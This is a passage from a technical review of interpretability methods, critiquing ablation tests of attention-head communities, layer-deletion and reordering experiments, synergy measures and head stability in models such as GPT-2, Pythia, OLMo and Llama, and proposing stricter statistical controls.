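| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

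(The layer-matched figure for GPT-2 small is 2.9% here and 1.9% in the previous table because Wang drew new random groups.)

GPT-2 medium provides the cleanest replication, and in one respect it is more convincing than GPT-2 small. Its five strongest induction heads account for only 4.7% of copying, so they can't explain the community's effect. But a model with 384 heads probably has other induction heads, so a useful control would be to remove the 47 heads with the highest induction scores. If that did the same damage as removing the community, the community would be no better than a list of heads ranked by behaviour.

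The results for the other models are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing the community, and Wang treats this as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of the model, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model had lost much more than its ability to copy.

Pythia-160m barely copies even before ablation. Its loss on the repeated tokens is 7.33 nats, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,500. The measured benefit is large only because its loss on the random tokens is extremely high, at 24.55 nats. Removing the whole community also did less damage than removing part of it.

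In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so there aren't enough other heads for a proper layer-matched control. Wang filled the gaps with 222 heads from the community itself, and ablating these control sets removed 90.5% of copying. Removing 443 heads from outside the community, about three quarters of all the heads there, reduced copying by only 2.9%. So copying depends on something in the community or in the layers where the community is concentrated. The result doesn't show that copying requires all 443 community heads, and the controls suggest that removing half of them is almost as damaging as removing them all.

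### Xu's five tests

Xu ran similar tests, called closure tests, on groups that came from clustering heads by when they focus. There were three differences from Wang's method. Xu set the heads' outputs to zero, used ordinary next-token prediction as well as an induction task, and measured loss, accuracy and the logit of the correct token. For each measure, the score is

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{controls}})}{\text{SD}(\Delta_{\text{controls}})},$$

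where $\Delta$ is the change caused by ablation and SD is the standard deviation over five random control groups. To pass, ablating the group must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the logit. At least one $z$ must exceed roughly 1.8 in size, and at most one of the five controls may raise the loss as much as the group does.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Mean change for controls | $z$, loss | $z$, accuracy | $z$, logit | Xu's verdict |
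|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 | Pass |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 | Fail |

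The OLMoE row covers the 637 texts whose routing pattern had produced the group. On the other 1,363 texts, removing the group lowered the loss even more, by 1.25 nats. Xu concludes that clustering can only identify candidate circuits and that ablation is needed to confirm them. The OLMoE result illustrates why this is sound advice, since the group had looked statistically convincing before the ablation.

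### Why the loss and the target logit disagree

For Pythia 1B on natural text, the loss gives a borderline score of 1.95 and the target logit gives a huge 52.5. The logit of the correct token fell by 3.00, yet the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. The two are related by

$$\text{loss} = \ln\sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{target}},$$

where $z_v$ is here the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the target logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. In other words, the other tokens' logits, or at least the high ones, fell by nearly as much.

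Such a shared fall does not change the model's predictions. With two tokens, logits of 12 and 10 give the first token a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 9 and 7. Xu nevertheless interprets the fall in the target logit as the loss of a specific computation, which later layers partly make up for, and recommends this logit as the main measure. This seems to be a mistake, because Xu describes the 3.00 as a fall in the log-probability of the correct token. The loss is the negative of that log-probability, so the log-probability fell by only 0.05.

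The ablation did cause some damage, lowering accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%. The loss may not reflect this because the model is badly overconfident on these texts. It gets more than a quarter of the tokens right, but its average loss is about 6 nats, compared with about 10.8 for uniform guessing. An ablation can lower such a model's loss by making its wrong answers less confident, even if the model also gets fewer tokens right. Removing random heads lowered the loss of both dense models on natural text, which is consistent with this explanation.

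The OLMoE test shows that the correct token's logit can be misleading. On the 637 texts, this logit fell by 1.52. A pass requires a fall, although Xu calls this the wrong direction. But the loss also fell, by 0.65 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token almost doubled. Accuracy hardly changed compared with the controls. The group therefore fails the test, but a lower loss without better accuracy is weak evidence that its heads were harming the model's predictions. The difference between the logits of the correct token and a plausible wrong token would be a better measure, because a shift shared by all tokens cancels out.

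### How much five controls can show

If a group is no different from its controls, it has the same chance as each of them of doing the most damage. With $n$ controls, of which $b$ do at least as much damage as the group, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + n}.$$

Wang and Xu each used five controls, so the smallest possible p-value with this method is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching the usual 0.05 level takes at least 19 controls, however large the effect.

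A $z$-score solves this problem only if the controls follow a normal distribution and five of them are enough to measure its spread. With a correction for the small number of controls, the three loss scores of 1.83, 1.95 and 2.05 correspond to one-sided p-values of roughly 0.07 to 0.09.

The score of 36.4 for OLMo 1B has a different problem. The five controls changed the loss by between −0.18 and −0.07 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.043, so any noticeable damage would get a very high score. Xu points out that the actual effect of 1.44 nats is smaller than the 1.85 nats in OLMo's synthetic test, which scored only 1.83 because its controls varied much more.

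The controls for the natural texts also don't appear to match the groups by layer. Xu's general protocol draws them from anywhere in the model, and the descriptions of these tests mention no exception. In OLMo 1B, all 10 heads in the group are in layers 0 and 1, but the model has 16 layers of 16 heads, so a random control of 10 heads would include on average only about one from those two layers. For Pythia 1B, a control of nine heads would include about two from the group's four layers. Accuracy in OLMo falls sharply, from 27.8% to 10.4%, but removing any 10 of the 32 heads in its first two layers might do the same.

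Zero ablation makes this more likely. Many of the labelled heads in the OLMo group attend mainly to the first token, so their output is nearly constant, and later layers may rely on it. Repeating the test with mean ablation would show how much of the damage came from losing that constant.

For the synthetic tests, Xu did draw the controls from the same layers as the group, and the scores were much lower. In Pythia 1B, though, the seven layers have 56 heads, so excluding the group's 25 leaves only 31 to choose from. Any two controls of 25 heads must share at least 19, so the five controls nearly repeat the same test.

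A more basic problem with OLMo's synthetic test is that the intact model gets only 1% of the texts right. Removing the five heads reduced the number of correct answers from 20 to 5 out of 2,000. An ablation can't show which heads perform a task that the model hardly performs. It shows only that these heads affect the predictions on such texts.

Xu also notes that removing the five heads raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in layer 0 did, and takes this as evidence that the group is minimal. But both ablations left the model with a higher loss than uniform guessing, so there was little performance left for the other 11 heads to affect. To show that the group is minimal, Xu would have to keep each of the five heads in turn and find that ablating the other four raises the loss less than ablating all five.

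These problems make it hard to tell whether the four passes and one failure reflect a difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE's group extends to layer 15, while the dense models' natural-text groups are in only the first few layers, and this difference in position alone could explain the different results. The dense-model tests also reuse the texts that produced the groups. This is a minor fault because the clustering used attention, not loss, but new texts would have been easy to add.

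### Testing the same heads during training

Xu also used group ablation to test whether a head's attention pattern shows when the head becomes useful. Xu took the heads that fit a template at the end of training and ablated them at earlier checkpoints. In the table, a positive $z$ for loss and a negative $z$ for accuracy mean that ablating these heads did more damage than the controls did. Selectivity is Xu's template score, with the same threshold of 30.

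| Model | Training tokens | Heads | Selectivity | $z$, loss | $z$, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 2 billion | First-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 20 billion | First-token | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 419 billion | First-token | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
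| OLMoE-1B-7B | 838 billion | First-token | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

An attention pattern can be a poor guide to how much a model relies on a head. At one stage in OLMo 1B's training, the heads that would later become first-token heads paid less attention to the first token than to a random position, but removing them reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did. In Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads already had a sharp attention pattern after a billion tokens, but removing them did no harm. In OLMoE, selectivity rose sixfold between the last two checkpoints, while the effect of removal on accuracy stayed about the same.

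Xu describes the OLMo result as function appearing before form, but the heads' early function may differ from their later one. At that stage, they could have been doing something unrelated to the first token. The conclusion also depends on accuracy alone, since the loss score of 0.4 is unremarkable.

The opposite case comes from a single checkpoint of one model. A simple explanation would be that the previous-token heads had formed but the induction heads that use their output had not. Ablating both kinds of head at closely spaced checkpoints would test this. If it is right, removing the previous-token heads should start to do damage when the induction heads appear.

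### A specification for GPT-2 small

A better version of Wang's test would take very little work. Niyigaba and colleagues used 20 draws each of three kinds of control: heads from anywhere in the model, heads matched by layer, and heads matched by degree. The following controls for the 30-head community in GPT-2 small would be stricter and include the missing one.

| Control groups | Draws | The community fails if |
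|---|---|---|
| 30 heads from outside the community, with the same number in each layer | 999 | 10 or more groups remove as much copying |
| The same, with total link weight within 10% of the community's | 999 | 10 or more groups remove as much copying |
| The five induction heads plus 25 from outside the community, matched by layer to the other members | 999 | 10 or more groups remove as much copying |

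Ten groups out of 999 would give a p-value of 0.011, just over a threshold of 0.01. If the community's heads have unusually many links, few groups will meet the 10% limit in the second row, and the researcher should widen that limit and report by how much. Testing all 2,997 groups on prompts like Wang's would take about 25 million tokens, which one GPU can process in well under an hour.

The main measure would be the share of copying lost under mean ablation. Accuracy on the repeated tokens and the logit difference between the right token and the strongest wrong one should also fall. If ablation lowers the loss on the repeated tokens, the community fails the test, whatever its $z$-score. GPT-2 small suits this test because it copies well before ablation. Its loss on repeated tokens is 0.21 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 81% for the right token.

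To test selectivity, the researcher would measure the loss on ordinary text separately for tokens that continue an earlier passage and tokens that don't. They would also test at least two tasks that the intact model does well and that don't depend on copying, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The IOI task would be a poor choice because the community includes two of the name-mover heads the model uses for it. If removing the community harms an unrelated task more than 95% of the layer-matched controls do, the community is generally important to the model and shouldn't count as an induction module.

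Based on Wang's figures, the community should easily pass the first comparison, since none of the five layer-matched controls removed more than 4.9% of copying. The third comparison is harder to predict. If the community failed it, the five induction heads would still matter, but there would be no evidence that the boundary drawn from the weights captured anything beyond them.

The same design would work for the other four communities once someone has proposed a function for each. Testing all five gives five chances for a community to pass by luck, so the threshold for each should drop from 0.01 to 0.002. With 999 draws, a community would then fail if more than one control group did at least as much damage.

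## Treating layers as modules

Layers are an attractive alternative to groups of heads because the architecture already defines their boundaries. But a single layer makes a poor structural module because its heads run in parallel, so the only connections inside a layer of GPT-2 small are from the heads to the MLP. Several consecutive layers are a better candidate if they depend on each other more than on the rest of the model and together perform a distinct function.

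### Similarity between layers

Researchers can look for such runs by comparing the residual stream at different depths. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two layers agree about which tokens resemble each other:

1. Run the model on $n$ tokens. Record the stream after one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the stream after another layer as the rows of $Y$, then subtract each column's mean.
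2. Compute $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when the first layer represents tokens $i$ and $j$ similarly.
3. Compare the two tables of similarities:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The result is 1 when the tables are identical except for scale and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a square heatmap, in which consecutive layers with similar streams form a bright block along the diagonal.

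A block of layers with similar representations is weak evidence of a module, because neighbouring layers share most of their stream by construction. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is a fifth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after one layer is then 0.98, and over ten layers it falls only to 0.82. Ten layers with unrelated functions would still look like a block. CKA can also hide differences. If a single direction holds 95% of the variance at two depths, CKA between them exceeds 0.99 even when the other directions have nothing in common. This is a risk in transformers with outlier dimensions.

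In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compared layers using cosine similarity instead of CKA. This is the stricter test within one model, because rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, but a later layer can't read a rotated stream with its existing weights. The 40 layers of Llama2-13B fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a large middle group, and the last one or two layers.

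### Deleting and reordering layers

Similar streams don't show that layers are interchangeable, so Sun and colleagues also rearranged the layers without retraining the model. They left the first and last few layers of Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers) alone and changed how the middle ones ran. From least to most harmful, the changes were roughly:

1. Run the middle layers side by side on the same input, average their outputs, and repeat until they have run three times.
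2. Run them in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them side by side once.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace each of them with a copy of the central layer.

The last result shows that the middle layers are not all identical, since replacing identical layers with copies of one of them would change nothing. Sun and colleagues also conclude from it that the layers have different functions. But skipping the layers did less damage than replacing them, so much of the harm must have come from applying one layer's update repeatedly, which pushed the residual stream out of its usual range.

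The benefit of repeating the side-by-side run is also weak evidence that the layers need each other's results. Averaging the outputs of $M$ layers keeps the original stream but divides the sum of their updates by $M$. One run therefore changes the stream too little, and further runs make up for it. This alone could explain why the best number of runs grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would be a better test.

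Most of these changes hurt mathematics and abstract reasoning more than other tasks. In one example, the side-by-side model set up the right multiplications for a shopping problem but calculated three times 16.50 as 50.50. Arithmetic may well depend on passing results from layer to layer. A double dissociation would also require a change that harms commonsense questions and spares mathematics.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, then measured the predictions on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, but this range must exclude the worst cases, which were at the ends of the model. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in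 Pythia, but not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also reported that only the first layer was crucial.

Elsewhere, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one layer, so many neighbouring layers don't need to run in exactly their trained order.

### Four stages of inference

Based on these and other results, Lad and colleagues propose that transformers process text in four stages. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

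| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about the midpoint |
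| Residual sharpening | Remove unwanted candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues call this a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may go through them differently. The evidence describes what is typical at each depth, averaged over many tokens. It doesn't show that the layers within a stage interact mainly with each other, so a model with no modules could still have these stages.

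### How newer models use their depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how deleting one layer affects every later one. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school-level maths problems. They ran each problem normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and compared what each later layer $l$ added to the stream:

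$$D(s,l) = \frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}.$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the layer's normal update and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ is its update after the deletion. A value of 0.2 means the update changed by a fifth of its own length. They took the maximum over positions and problems, so a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up.

Deleting a layer from the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers. Deleting one from the second half changed later updates much less, but affected the output probabilities about as much as deleting an early layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction. If so, the second half of the model is not a structural module, because its layers serve the same purpose but barely interact.

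They also deleted layers at early positions only and found that, for most layers in the second half, this hardly affected later positions. The architecture explains part of this, because a late layer's output can reach later positions only through the few attention layers above it. But the effect dropped sharply near the middle, where about 40 layers remain, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

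The boundary may differ between models or types of measurement. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports similar deletions, with Qwen3-8B as its main model, and finds that the middle layers influenced later layers the most.

### Three reasons a model can survive a deletion

If a model still works without a layer, the layer may be independent, it may be redundant, or it may contribute little. Later layers do not use the output of an independent layer, so deleting it removes only its direct contribution to the prediction. If the layer is redundant, other layers already do the same work or compensate after the deletion, which is called self-repair.

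These possibilities are hard to distinguish using $D(s,l)$ alone. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B were smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. Removing a smaller update disturbs later layers less, even if they read it. Dividing $D(s,l)$ by the relative size of the deleted update would partly correct for this.

Three further measurements would separate the explanations. All of them use the difference between the logits of the right token and a plausible wrong one:

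1. Run the intact model and subtract layer $s$'s update from the final stream only, keeping the final normalization factor fixed. The fall in the logit difference is the layer's direct contribution.
2. Skip layer $s$ and let the later layers respond. This gives the total loss.
3. Skip layer $s$ together with each other layer in turn. The excess is the joint loss minus the two separate losses.

The results might look like this for three invented layers:

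| Invented layer | Direct contribution | Loss when skipped | Largest excess with another layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Small contribution | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Skipping either the redundant layer or its partner alone lowers the logit by only 0.1, but skipping both lowers it by 1.0. The small layer must also have a low $D(s,l)$, because a layer whose helpful and harmful effects cancel would have the same row in the table.

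Testing every pair of layers is practical, since GPT-2 small has only 66 pairs and Llama 3.1 70B has 3,160. As with heads, testing pairs would miss redundancy among three or more layers. The excesses could also serve as links in a graph of layers, which would show whether some runs of layers depend on each other unusually strongly.

### Wang's connections added up by layer

A graph of layers can also be built from the weights. Wang pairs each head in one layer with each head in another and scores every pair on three channels. In GPT-2 small, this gives 144 pairs and 432 scores for each pair of layers. The strength of the link between two layers is the share of scores at least two standard deviations above chance minus the share at least two below. The same calculation covers MLP neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding.

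The heads of layer 0 couple weakly to layers 1 to 7 and to the neurons in their own layer, but strongly to the last two layers and the unembedding. Wang infers that layer 0 writes for the end of the network. This may be true of its heads, but the damage done by deleting the whole layer suggests that the rest of the model depends on it too. The middle layers may rely on its MLP.

Heads in layers 2 to 6 write mainly to the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to avoid each other. This avoidance resembles the independence Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of a much larger model. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the positional embedding, and almost all the others avoid it. Neurons read the token embedding more strongly in deeper layers, with a net share of 8% in layer 0 and 88% in layer 11.

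A net share near zero can mean either that scores are close to chance or that strong coupling and strong avoidance cancel out. The net share over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is about 5%, even though nearly 90% of scores are far from chance. Separate maps for queries, keys and values would be more informative.

The band of links between nearby layers also doesn't divide naturally into runs. If 12 layers are each linked equally to the next three, cutting them in half gives a modularity $Q$ of 0.30, and moving the cut by one layer still gives 0.28. A search for communities would find a division with a fairly high $Q$, although no boundary is special. Researchers would therefore need to compare the real layer graph with random graphs that keep the same average link strength at each distance.

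Each community in Wang's head graph spans at least eight layers. This isn't evidence against modules made of consecutive layers, because the method for selecting links removes any general tendency for nearby layers to couple more strongly.

### Heads that combine information

Middle layers may still have a distinctive role. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used the distinction between synergy and redundancy to look for heads that combine information. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record whether they match. We can't work out the record from either coin alone, but we can from both together, so the information is synergistic. If both coins always showed the same face and we recorded that face, either coin would be enough, and the information would be redundant.

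They had models generate 100 tokens per prompt and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two lengths at one token carried about both lengths at the next. The synergy score is the part of this information that the two heads carry only together, at both tokens. The redundancy score is the part that each head carries on its own, also at both tokens. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads by each score, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

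Heads with high synergy were concentrated in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports the same concentration in Qwen3-8B, using the difference between the two scores instead of their ranks.

The redundancy graph was consistently more modular than the synergy graph, so the middle layers might be the least modular part of a model. But a fair comparison would need a random baseline for each graph.

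The measure also reduces each head to one number per token. As with other links based on activity, a high score doesn't show that two heads contribute to the same computation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that the method covers only pairs of heads, because a full decomposition over all heads is intractable.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that adding noise to the 25% of heads with the highest synergy ranks reduced accuracy on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones. The high-synergy heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the larger drop may reflect the importance of those layers rather than of the heads themselves. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would be needed to tell the two apart.

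*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* gives better evidence about the middle layers by examining the content of the stream. It uses sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, written in two vocabularies with no words in common. CKA between the two versions was highest in the middle layers. Classifiers trained to recognize the patterns from a layer's updates in one vocabulary also transferred best to the other vocabulary in these layers. The middle layers therefore seem to represent the pattern in a way that depends less on the words.

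### Whether the map survives retraining

A map of one trained model may not apply to another model trained the same way. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 small designs from different random starts, training each two- to eight-layer design 50 times and each GPT-2 small design five times. On 100 prompts, they compared each head's attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of each other run. A head's stability is its best cosine similarity in each of the other runs, averaged over those runs.

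Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. Middle-layer heads were also the most distinct from other heads in their layer.

These two results partly overlap, because when all the heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, any of them will have a good match in another run. A fairer score would subtract the head's best match among the other heads in its own layer of the same model. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so the exact values depend on the prompt length used in the test.

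Instability also depends on training, not just on the architecture. Bali and colleagues found that training with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks weights towards zero separately from its main update, made heads in the deeper models more stable. AdamW barely changed how well the models predicted text.

The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads in Bali and colleagues' results, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity between attention patterns, so the two values aren't on the same scale. Both runs also process the same tokens, which should make their streams somewhat alike.

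A module map that lists heads by number describes only one trained model, but depth carries over better between models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched heads at a similar depth, though the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out across layers. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B best predicted layers at the same relative depth in Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers are therefore a better unit for comparing models, though groups of heads remain better candidates for modules within a single model.

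Testing whether Wang's communities recur across training runs would take little compute. Bali and colleagues have released their retrained versions of GPT-2 small, five for each of two optimizers, and Wang's map takes about 15 seconds to build for a model of this size. A researcher could pair the heads of two runs one to one and compare the partitions with the adjusted Rand index. A bad pairing would lower the index even if both runs had the same modules, so it would also help to check, without pairing heads, whether the induction heads in each run share a community and whether ablating that community removes more copying than ablating matched controls.
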